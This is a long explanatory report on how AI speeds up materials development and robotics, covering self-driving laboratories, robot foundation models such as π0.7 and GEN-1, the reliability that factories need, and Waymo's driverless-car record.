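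Qualification requires samples from real production, so much of it cannot start until scale-up is well advanced. Aircraft designers often use a strength value that at least 99% of pieces will exceed, with 95% confidence. If they assume nothing about how strength varies, they have to test 299 pieces and use the weakest result, because the chance that none of the 299 falls in the weakest 1% is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 0.05. The pieces should also come from several batches.

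Other tests are slow because they measure ageing, which heat can speed up. For a typical reaction with an energy barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, going from 40°C to 80°C makes ageing about 19 times faster, so a test of ten years' ageing takes about six months. The hot test is valid only if the material fails in the same way at both temperatures. A plastic that softens at 70°C, for example, would fail at 80°C because it softened, which wouldn't happen in use at 40°C.

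Computer models can shorten these stages too. The American company QuesTek used physical models of how alloys form to design a landing-gear steel, Ferrium S53, and took about a decade to get it onto a military aircraft in 2010. Engineers also used such models to estimate, from a few early batches, how much the strength of later batches would vary. The models were conventional and didn't use neural networks, and people still had to melt and test the steel. But this is a good precedent for using AI in qualification, where fewer test pieces might give the same confidence if regulators accept the model.

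### How a self-driving laboratory picks an experiment

Most current AI effort goes into the first two stages. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry out most of them. Examples include A-Lab, the Berkeley system that tried to make predicted crystals, and AutoBot, which makes thin films of halide perovskites, a family of solar-cell materials. AutoBot varies four settings: when to add a crystallisation agent, how hot to heat the film, how long to heat it, and how humid to keep the chamber (Nanowerk, 2025).

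After each measurement, the software updates a surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for the real experiment. For every recipe nobody has tried, the surrogate gives a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ. An acquisition rule then turns these into a score. A common one is

score = μ + κσ

where κ sets how much the software values uncertainty. Suppose κ is 1 and the surrogate predicts a film quality of 80, give or take 2, for one recipe and 74, give or take 10, for another. The scores are 82 and 84, so the robot makes the second film. If its quality turns out to be 70, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and becomes more certain about them, and the robot probably tries the first recipe next. Another popular rule, expected improvement, picks the recipe that is likely to beat the best result so far by the most on average.

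The AI that ran chiller plants, by contrast, usually penalised uncertain settings, because a bad setting could breach a safety limit, while a bad film wastes only some time and ingredients.

### How much faster these laboratories learn

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that compared such software with another way of choosing experiments. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

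acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the software needs

The factor is the number of tries a reference method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the number an AI-guided search needs to reach the same performance. The median factor was 6, and the range was 1.3 to 100. The most common reference is random choice, which has an even chance of finding one of the best 1% of recipes within 69 tries. A factor of 6 would cut that to about 12.

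| Goal | Reference method | Factor | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductive metal films | Random choice | 100 | Past data |
| Tough printed structures | Regular grid | 18 | New physical experiments |
| Concrete strength and flow | Another algorithm | 5 | Past data |
| Best synthesis temperature | Human experts | 1.3 | Simulation |

The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search in a model fitted to experimental data, where 100 guided steps matched 10,000 random ones. Seven of the 33 factors in the review come from running new physical experiments with both methods. Their median is 18, which is higher than the overall median. But only about 40% of the papers on self-driving laboratories reported any such comparison, and researchers with poor results have less reason to publish one.

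Few chemists choose experiments at random, so comparisons with people matter most, but there are very few of them. In the last row of the table, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. That problem had a single variable, which suits people. In a harder test with ten variables, 50 expert chemists competed with software to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists were ahead by 15% after five experiments, but the software overtook them by the fifteenth. The software found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

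The advantage seems to grow with the number of variables. Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery more* (2026) describes a laboratory that varied 12 settings for depositing catalysts and tested about 1,200 recipes in roughly 3,000 hours. Testing every combination of just three values per setting would require 531,441 recipes and take about 150 years at the same pace. After the laboratory's tests, the researchers checked promising recipes by hand.

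Adesiji and colleagues also found that the software's advantage over random choice peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks, because with enough experiments random choice finds good recipes too. A laboratory that could test nearly every recipe cheaply would therefore gain little from using software to choose among them.

Running experiments quickly is a separate gain. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany has built a platform called E-MAP to investigate thousands of material variants, according to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*. KIT's *Materials Discovery* says its robots prepare semiconductor inks, deposit thin films and measure them inside a sealed glovebox, under strictly defined conditions. These features make experiments more numerous and more consistent, however they are chosen. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments.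 Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

The two gains multiply, so a laboratory that needs a sixth as many experiments and runs ten times as many a day finishes in a sixtieth of the time. In the 20-year project, though, a sixfold speed-up already cuts the first two stages from six years to one. A 60-fold speed-up would save less than another year and leave the remaining 14 years unchanged.

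Acceleration factors also leave out the time people spend building the laboratory, deciding what to measure and repairing faults. At A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the work until a graduate student logs in, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. The software optimises whatever the robot measures, but a film that performs well on a small piece of glass on the first day may perform badly across a whole panel after ten years outdoors.

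### The economic evidence that collapsed

Experiment counts do not show whether a company ends up with more products. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a paper that seemed to answer this, about an AI tool for materials research at an American company with over 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations.

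In May 2025, after a confidential review, the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) also includes a statement from Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two economists thanked in the paper. They said nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion, and that they were speaking out because it was already influencing projections about AI and science.

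The 44% figure provides no evidence of AI's effect, because the paper's data are unreliable. This doesn't show that the true effect is zero, since MIT reviewed the paper and did not measure the effect itself. Slow later stages could still produce the pattern the paper claimed, in which a large gain in new materials shrinks by the time it reaches products.

No sound study of similar scope seems to have replaced it. The census research by McElheran and colleagues covers factories that use AI and offers little evidence about laboratories that invent materials. Adesiji and colleagues only count experiments. A convincing study would give the tools to randomly chosen teams, let outsiders check the company's records, and follow each material until it sold or failed. Following the materials could take a decade, so early results would have to rely on patents or prototypes, which are weaker measures.

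### Money raised and things made

Investors have not waited for such a study and are funding companies based on what they expect AI to achieve. In June 2026, the British start-up CuspAI was reportedly raising $400 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion (Dina, *CuspAI*, 2026). In the same month, Orbital Industries raised $50 million to discover materials with AI (Tech Times, *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials*, 2026).

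The Californian company Periodic Labs started in 2025 with $300 million. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on DeepMind's crystal predictor GNoME. Its first model, Periodic Neon, came out in September 2026 and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which is where A-Lab's automated analysis went wrong. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Fedus, says the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. The model is a useful tool for discovering materials, but that is a different achievement from producing a material that someone can buy.

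Fedus also said he was surprised when, soon after the company set up a small laboratory, its scientists and engineers told him they could not make sense of so much data and needed help. When a laboratory produces data that fast, interpretation becomes the bottleneck, and AI can plausibly speed it up.

Lila Sciences, another American start-up, has robotic laboratories that run experiments for customers. On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced a programme of up to $100 million in which its researchers will use these laboratories. The first targets include coolants for data centres, lower-carbon fuels and coatings for packaging. Newsroom America reports that Amazon will count a material as a discovery only if it works in real use. A coolant, for example, has to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. This is a much better test than counting predicted crystals, but the programme is too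 new for any material to have passed it.

The US Department of Energy announced the Genesis Mission in autumn 2025 to speed up research with AI. AZoM's *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the large scientific instruments and collected data that SLAC, a national laboratory in California, contributes. In October 2026 the department funded a SLAC-led project on autonomous research into catalysts, and SLAC (2026) lists eight more Genesis projects in which it will play a key role. SLAC also leads a project to turn existing research facilities into self-driving laboratories, according to AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026). These awards pay for future work. Software has produced more finished results, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate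 discovery of new materials* (2026) describes one example, in which researchers at Argonne, another of the department's laboratories, built AI agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish.

### What people can buy

As of late 2026, there is little public evidence that anyone sells an AI-discovered compound in industrial volume. The reported successes are mostly laboratory results. Khan reports that Dunia Innovations, a Berlin company, ran more than 2,500 tests on additives for supercapacitors, which store charge for quick release. The best formulation stored 45% more. The University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium, which works on self-driving laboratories, states in its *Impact Report* (2026) that a company it produced finds cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times faster than usual methods. That figure covers the speed of the search, not sales. The consortium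 describes itself as still in its build phase.

The absence of known AI-designed products on the market is weak evidence against AI's usefulness in developing materials. GNoME appeared in 2023, and a compound from its list would go on sale in 2034 if it took as long to reach customers as lithium cobalt oxide did. Companies also keep their formulas secret, so some products on sale may be AI-designed without outsiders knowing it.

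New mixtures of familiar ingredients can come into use much faster than new compounds. In 2025 Meta and the cement company Amrize poured a concrete mix designed with AI at a data centre in Minnesota. The suppliers, mixers and trucks already existed, and engineers routinely judge a concrete mix by crushing samples after 28 days. Concrete is one of the most heavily used materials on Earth, so a slightly better mix could matter more for infrastructure than a remarkable new compound. But this pour was a pilot, and builders still have to show that the mix is durable and worth its price when made with local sand, stone and cement.

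### More measurements or more simulation?

Companies that want AI to design materials have to decide where its training data will come from. One option is to simulate the properties of millions of candidates, then make only the best. Simulation is cheap and consistent, and it can cover elements that are too toxic or expensive to try casually. It works well when the useful property is a property of the perfect crystal and the calculation is known to be accurate for that family of materials.

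The other option is a data factory, a laboratory that makes and measures huge numbers of materials under standard conditions, mainly to train general models. Published recipes have gaps, and Fedus points out that failures are rarely published, so the examples in a model trained on published work are almost all successes. A data factory can record each failure and the exact conditions that led to it.

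Collecting experimental data is slow, however. At the Taiwanese and American catalyst laboratory's pace of 2.5 hours per recipe, one production line would need more than 28 years to make 100,000 measurements, and 28 lines would need about a year. Even 100,000 measurements might cover too few compositions, since each composition must be measured separately for each heat treatment. Instruments also drift and chambers get dirty, so a model may learn errors specific to one laboratory. The most valuable records, about yields and failures in full-scale production, probably belong to large manufacturers that have no reason to share them.

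Periodic combines language models, simulation and its own experiments, which seems sensible. The case for experiments is stronger for steel, concrete and most other structural materials, because their strength depends heavily on features that simulations of perfect crystals omit. Neither simulation nor experiment produces much data about scale-up or ageing unless someone pays for larger samples and longer tests.

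Specialised laboratories are also expensive to build. An alternative is to put a robot in a laboratory designed for people. Khan describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved between ordinary instruments and ran 688 experiments in eight days to improve a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a reaction. If robots could operate any equipment and perform any task, existing laboratories could produce far more data without new buildings.

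## How AI learns to control robots

Robots that could use ordinary equipment would be useful well beyond laboratories, because building, repair and factory work consist largely of handling objects. Factories have used robots since the early 1960s, but a conventional industrial robot repeats a programmed path, and engineers have to arrange its surroundings so that every part arrives in the same position. Developers of robot foundation models want robots that can work in disordered surroundings. These models are large neural networks, trained on many tasks and robots, that turn camera images and instructions into movements.

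### Moravec's paradox and the missing data

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, still held in 2026. That year AI systems settled decades-old conjectures, but when the robot model π0.7 tried to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed only part of the task after a few false starts, according to its developer, Physical Intelligence (*π0.7*, 2026).

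Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People use the older skills without effort, so they cannot easily write them down as rules.

A second explanation is that robots lack training data. A language model can learn from a web page as it is, by practising predicting each next word. A robot needs records that pair what its sensors measured with what its motors did, and the web has almost none. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, note that standard web collections of text and images contain no robot actions, sensor readings over time or interaction with the physical world. A video of someone tightening a bolt shows the hand turning, but not how hard the fingers press.

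Robot models have been trained on far less data than language models. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, which would take over a billion hours to read aloud. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained its first robot model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Hours of speech and hours of movement are not equivalent, but the gap is a hundred thousandfold, large enough that a rough comparison is sufficient. If missing data explains most of the paradox, the paradox should weaken as companies collect more robot data.

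### From camera image to movement in π0.7

π0.7 came out in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe it in unusual detail. It has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and it controls a robot in a repeating cycle:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including one on each wrist, and sensors report the angle of every joint. The model can also receive earlier frames, one second apart, which help it keep track of what has already happened.
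2. A prompt gives the task and its context. One example has the task "peel vegetables", the current subtask "pick up the peeler", a speed, a quality score and a statement that the robot should make no mistakes.
3. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters combines the images and the prompt. Physical Intelligence started from Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from text and pictures, so it could recognise a peeler before any robot training.
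4. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the larger network's internal results to produce a chunk of 50 small movements. On most of the robots this covers one second.
5. Simple motor controllers carry out the first 15 or 25 movements. By then the model has a new chunk ready, based on newer images.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching. During training, it receives a mixture of a demonstrated movement *a* and random noise ε:

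x = (1 − τ)ε + τa

When τ is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when τ is 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in a model that controls several robots at once. To produce a new movement, π0.7 starts from noise and takes five steps in the predicted direction. If the noise put a joint at 90° and the correct angle was 40°, each step would ideally move it by 10°.

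Flow matching lets a robot learn from demonstrations that differ without averaging them. Suppose half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right. A network that learned the average path would knock the cup over, but flow matching produces a path on one side or the other, depending on the random noise it starts from.

For longer jobs, a second model can choose the subtasks, and a third can draw a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture conveys details that words leave out, such as where to hold a refrigerator handle. In one test, robots trained to move food from a refrigerator to a microwave had to do the reverse. The pictures were critical to success, because without them the model tended to move the food in the direction it had learned.

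### Where the training examples come from

Training data traditionally comes from demonstrations, in which a person moves the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the images and joint movements. Training adjusts the network until it gives the recorded movements a high probability. Small errors can build up, because each one moves the arm to a position that the demonstrators never reached, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Predicting movements in chunks reduces this problem. Kadam and Parsa report that the system that introduced this method learned fine two-handed skills from just 50 demonstrations.

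Every hour of teleoperation takes up a robot and a trained operator, so developers are reluctant to discard any of the data. π0.7 can learn even from clumsy and failed attempts, because its training prompts include labels for the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, the prompt specifies top quality and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding by training models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the human demonstrations, and on all of them. Models trained with the labels kept improving as worse examples were added, whereas the extra data could make models trained without them worse.

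Wearable devices make it possible to collect training data without a robot. Generalist, another American start-up, has people wear low-cost devices during ordinary activities. Its model GEN-1, from April 2026, learned from over 500,000 hours of these recordings before it received any robot data. At $30 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, the recordings would have cost about $15 million. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, so the lack of a ready-made archive may be a temporary obstacle. People also move faster with their own hands than by remote control, where they feel no forces and see the scene with a delay. But human hands differ from robot grippers, so GEN-1 still needs about an hour of robot data for each use.

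Simulation is even cheaper. Nvidia's GR00T N1 learned partly from 780,000 simulated sequences, and Qwen-VLA from 7.2 million. General-purpose AI models can now help to build the simulations. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's Argon made a virtual copy of a pedal bin and practised on it before controlling a real four-legged robot, which had to step on the pedal and throw away a can. Simulated practice works best when the physics is simple. Cloth, cables and sticky or slippery surfaces are hard to simulate accurately, and a robot that has practised with the wrong friction may drop the real object.

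With reinforcement learning, robots improve through their own attempts. Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, trains one network to estimate how well a job is going, and then labels each action by its advantage:

advantage = how well things turned out − how well the network expected them to turn out

If a good grasp raises a shirt-folding robot's estimated chance of success from 60% to 75%, that grasp has an advantage of 15 percentage points. In RECAP, the network controlling the robot learns which actions go with high advantages, and at run time it is prompted to produce those actions. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest of the laundry, espresso and box-assembly tasks, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The training attempts happen in real time on real robots, which can break things while they learn. π0.7, a single general model, later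 learned from recordings of the RECAP robots and matched their performance.

### GEN-0's scaling law

Language models improve predictably with more data, and investors in robotics hope for the same. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports such a pattern for GEN-1's predecessor. The error in predicting the next movement followed a power law:

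L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error on a particular kind of task, D is the amount of general training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

The law's formula lets the error fall to zero, but some error must remain because two people never pick up a shirt in exactly the same way. Customers also care whether the robot finishes the job, and the law only describes how well the model predicts movements. Generalist compared versions of the model on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which version was running, and the versions trained on a larger amount of general data succeeded more often. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, also needed over 550 hours of data on the specific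 tasks.

Model size also mattered. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Researchers had seen language models stall this way only at around 10 million parameters. Generalist links this to Moravec's paradox, since physical skill seems to need a much larger network before more data can help. Still, 7 billion parameters is small for a modern language model, so computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle to training.

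The variety of a robot's training data may matter more than the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of the robot data used to train the model π0.7, it did much worse on new tasks. Removing a random 20% did far less harm. A million recordings of one warehouse job would therefore prepare a robot poorly for plumbing.

### What the 2026 models can do

On tasks in its training data, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the training data is so large that they can hardly tell which tasks are truly new. For instance, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer only after a long search.

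With the air fryer, Physical Intelligence also taught the robot in a new way, through spoken instructions. The robot did much better when a person talked it through the job step by step than it did on its own. The company then used those instructions to train the model that chooses subtasks. After that, the robot did the job without help about as well as it had with a coach, and nobody had to demonstrate any movements.

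In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, while ten expert operators controlling the arms remotely succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators had an average of 375 hours of remote-control practice across all kinds of robot, but they had never folded shirts with these arms before and would presumably have improved. The result shows that skills can transfer from cheap robots to strong ones, which matters for construction and heavy industry, where demonstrations are expensive.

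Generalist reports that GEN-1 raised average success from 64% to 99%. The averages match three tasks:

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The failure rate fell 36-fold, while the general training data slightly less than doubled from GEN-0's 270,000 hours, so most of the gain probably came from something other than more data. Generalist also credits better algorithms, reinforcement learning and human guidance. The company says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, so the table shows what the method can do on suitable jobs.

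Generalist also shows long runs without human help, in which robots fold over 200 boxes and pack blocks 1,800 times. A robot with a 99% success rate would have a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row and practically no chance of packing blocks correctly 1,800 times in a row, so the block-packing robot must be far more reliable than 99%. The box run is weaker evidence of such reliability, because a company that films several long runs can publish the best one.

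Work for customers is a harder test. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two partners that use an earlier model, π0.6, in their robots. Weave's robot, which folds laundry in San Francisco, ran on its own 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Ultra's robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse and, over one full shift, reached 96.4% autonomy. In both cases, remote staff stepped in when the model got stuck. Training the model on Weave's data halved interventions per load, so data from robots already at work can improve later ones.

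At 92% autonomy, a robot needs a person's help for almost five minutes of every hour. One person could in theory look after 12 robots, but if each robot got stuck at random, two or more would need help at once about a quarter of the time. With six robots per person, this falls to about 8% of the time.

Newer results from autumn 2026 are in the same range. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released on November 10, picked and packed parts successfully 96% of the time in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz. Wu and colleagues averaged 78.8% on four real tasks that need several robots to cooperate. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on November 12. *Google Adds Gemini 4 Neon With Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 58 Score* (Hunt, 2026) calls it a robotics model, but *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents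 it as a fast general model for software agents and everyday tasks.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time can still fail often, because physical jobs have many steps. It would complete a 20-step job with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Failures also add up when a robot repeats one short action all day. At 165 picks an hour, a 99% success rate means about 1.7 failures an hour.

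| Success per action | Success over 20 steps | Failures at 165 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 44% | 6.6 an hour |
| 99% | 82% | 1.7 an hour |
| 99.9% | 98% | One every 6 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | One every 61 hours |

These figures assume that failures are independent and final. If the robot can retry a step after 80% of failures, with the same 99% chance of success, its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 82% to 96%. This is why Generalist emphasizes what it calls improvisation, such as putting down a badly held washer and picking it up again. But some failures, such as a broken window or a cable cut too short, can't be fixed by trying again.

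The number of robot failures a workplace can tolerate depends on how much work each one delays. In *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, O'Shei (2026) contrasts folding laundry, where a missed corner wastes a second, with a car factory, where a dropped bracket can stop the line. He argues that a production manager needs thousands of consecutive cycles without a manual reset.

A hypothetical assembly line gives a rough estimate of how reliable factory robots need to be. The line has 20 robot stations with no stock of parts between them, and each cycle takes one minute. Any failure stops the whole line for two minutes. If each station succeeds 99% of the time, the average cycle takes 1.4 minutes and output falls by 29%. At 99.9% the loss is about 4%, and at 99.99% it is 0.4%. A line like this would need each station to fail only about once in 10,000 cycles, a failure rate a hundred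 times lower than GEN-1's headline figure implies. Keeping stocks of parts between stations would relax the requirement, but they would take up space and cost money.

The same failure can cost very different amounts. In the warehouse, if a remote worker paid $30 an hour needs one minute to fix each failure, 1.7 failures an hour cost less than a dollar an hour. On a car line where a lost minute costs $5,000, a two-minute stop costs $10,000. A robot that saves $40 an hour in wages would have to run for 250 hours between stops to cover that cost.

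Who bears that cost depends on the contract. Ultra and Weave employ the people who step in, so they pay for recoveries and have to cover them in their prices. This gives them a strong reason to reduce failures, and the corrections become training data, but an impressive robot can still lose money for its maker. A factory that buys robots outright would use its own staff for recoveries and absorb the lost production, unless the seller agreed to compensate it. As with AI that controls cooling plants, a cautious owner will want either a long track record or a seller who shares the loss.

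### Developers' tests and outside tests

Most of the figures above come from companies that sell the models. These companies chose the tasks, robots and lighting, and had time to adjust everything beforehand. Standard benchmarks only partly solve this problem. Kadam and Parsa report that one team raised a model's average score on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1% by fine-tuning it differently. They also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Such a model has probably learned where the objects usually are, which is of little use on a building site.

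RoboArena, which Pranav Atreya, Karl Pertsch and colleagues presented in 2025, tests models in the real world in a way that is harder to prepare for. Evaluators at seven universities and institutes set up tasks of their own choice on the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator runs two models on the same task without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The first study collected over 600 such comparisons among seven models, and a statistical model turned them into a ranking. The simplest version of such a model gives each robot model a strength *s* and assumes

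chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

so a model that is three times as strong as another should win 75% of their comparisons.

The variety of tasks and rooms makes this study a much better guide to general ability than a developer's demonstration. But a model can win nearly every comparison and still fail half its tasks, so the results don't show how reliable it is, which is what a factory owner most needs to know. The study also predates π0.7 and GEN-1, and used only one kind of arm. It isn't fully independent, since Pertsch and Levine worked on both the study and π0.7, although the blind comparisons limit any bias. A company that wants to buy robots would learn more from a month of records from a customer's site, with every intervention counted, than from either kind of test.

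### The dispute over touch

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that more of the same kind of data will make robots dexterous. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that human dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He cited experiments in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, although their eyes and muscles worked normally.

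Brooks also points out that in speech and image recognition, engineers had spent decades finding good ways to capture and prepare the data before neural networks took over. Nobody has done the same for touch, so he expects that however much video of people's hands companies collect, it will leave out the information that matters most.

Some results from Google support Brooks. In July 2026 the company tested Gemini Robotics 2 on a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human form) with many-fingered hands. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the success rate was 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% for screwing one in, 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for a task with a resealable bag. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the threads, which people do largely by feel. Two arms with simple grippers scored 74% on general picking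 and placing, though this was an easier task. Generalist partly attributes the slowness of teleoperation to the lack of force feedback, which also supports Brooks.

The reply is that robots can do more without touch than he suggests. Every robot in the π0.7 experiments had parallel-jaw grippers, two flat fingers that open and close. The model received only images, joint positions and the prompt, yet it peeled vegetables, made espresso, replaced a bag in a bin and turned a shirt inside out. Wrist cameras show cloth bending and objects slipping, and a joint that stops short of its target angle is an indirect sign of contact. Software can also change the method to suit the hardware. Operators of the smaller robots had tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table, but with the heavy arms π0.7 grasped it from straight above, which suited the arms' shape better.

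Teleoperation strengthens this reply. The experts who folded shirts by remote control could not feel the fabric either, so touch isn't strictly necessary for a task they can do through a gripper and a few cameras. Brooks may still be right about harder tasks, such as finding a loose nut behind a pipe, where the cameras see nothing and people work by feel. This suggests that the need for touch varies from job to job. In a new factory, engineers can redesign parts and tools to suit a gripper, which they can't do for the wiring of an old building.

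Before buying robots for a job, contractors can also test it cheaply by having a skilled operator try it through the robot's cameras and grippers. If the operator can do it, the main things still missing are data and reliability. If the operator fails after plenty of practice, the robot probably needs better hands or a sense of touch. Software may sometimes succeed where the operator failed, though, because it reacts faster than a person working over a delayed video link.

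## Driverless cars as a measured case

A driverless car is a robot that has to avoid touching things, so it does not need fingers or a sense of touch. Few other machines with learned controllers have operated among the public for years and have crash records that outsiders can check. The best records come from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### From a test car to half a million rides a week

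Google started its driverless car project in 2009. In October 2010 it announced that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads, with a person ready to take over. The public could not pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel until ten years later.

Waymo received a permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*). It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Passengers could ride on freeways from November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*).

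Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, so they doubled about every five months. The same article described a million a week as likely by early 2026. In November 2026 Fortune put the figure at more than half a million, which means the latest doubling took around a year and a half.

Waymo's fleet has 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That works out at roughly 16 rides per car per day, so Waymo cannot grow much further without more cars. On the scale of evidence used for other technologies, this is clearly paid use but far from changing national statistics. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 15,000.

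### What the years went on

Part of the work was on sensors and maps. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo also needs a detailed map of an area's lanes, kerbs and traffic lights before its cars can serve that area. Better neural networks help a car cope when the street no longer matches the map, but someone still has to drive the streets to make the map.

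Rare events took longer to measure. Human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A developer with 100 test cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would need almost nine years to cover that distance, and doing so once without a death would prove little about the cars' safety.

Even Waymo's present record is too short to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, as Waymo acknowledges. At the human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in only two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 6% chance of doing that well by luck.

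Developers use simulation to avoid some of this waiting. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Faster computers and better models make such tests cheaper to run, but the results depend on how realistically the simulation reproduces the behaviour of everyone else on the road.

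Remote assistance let Waymo start before its software could handle everything. When a car encounters something it cannot interpret, it can request information from a person at a remote centre and then continue driving itself. Better AI should make these requests rarer. Remote assistance works better on city streets than on freeways, because a car that needs help on a city street can usually stop and wait for a minute.

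Permits added months. California requires a developer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a service. The minimum for ordinary cars is 50,000 test miles in each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about two hours, so the mileage itself is not an obstacle.

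The approvals take longer. On November 21, 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cleared Waymo to expand to places including San Diego and Sacramento and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai, according to Waymo's filing with the state's utilities commission, which oversees paid rides. Waymo submitted that filing on January 28, 2026, sent a supplement on May 15 and received the commission's approval on August 14 (CPUC, 2026). That was almost nine months after the DMV's approval, and Waymo spent some of that time preparing its own documents.

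Finally, Waymo has to buy cars, fit them with sensors, and find depots where staff can charge, clean and repair them, none of which the driving software does.

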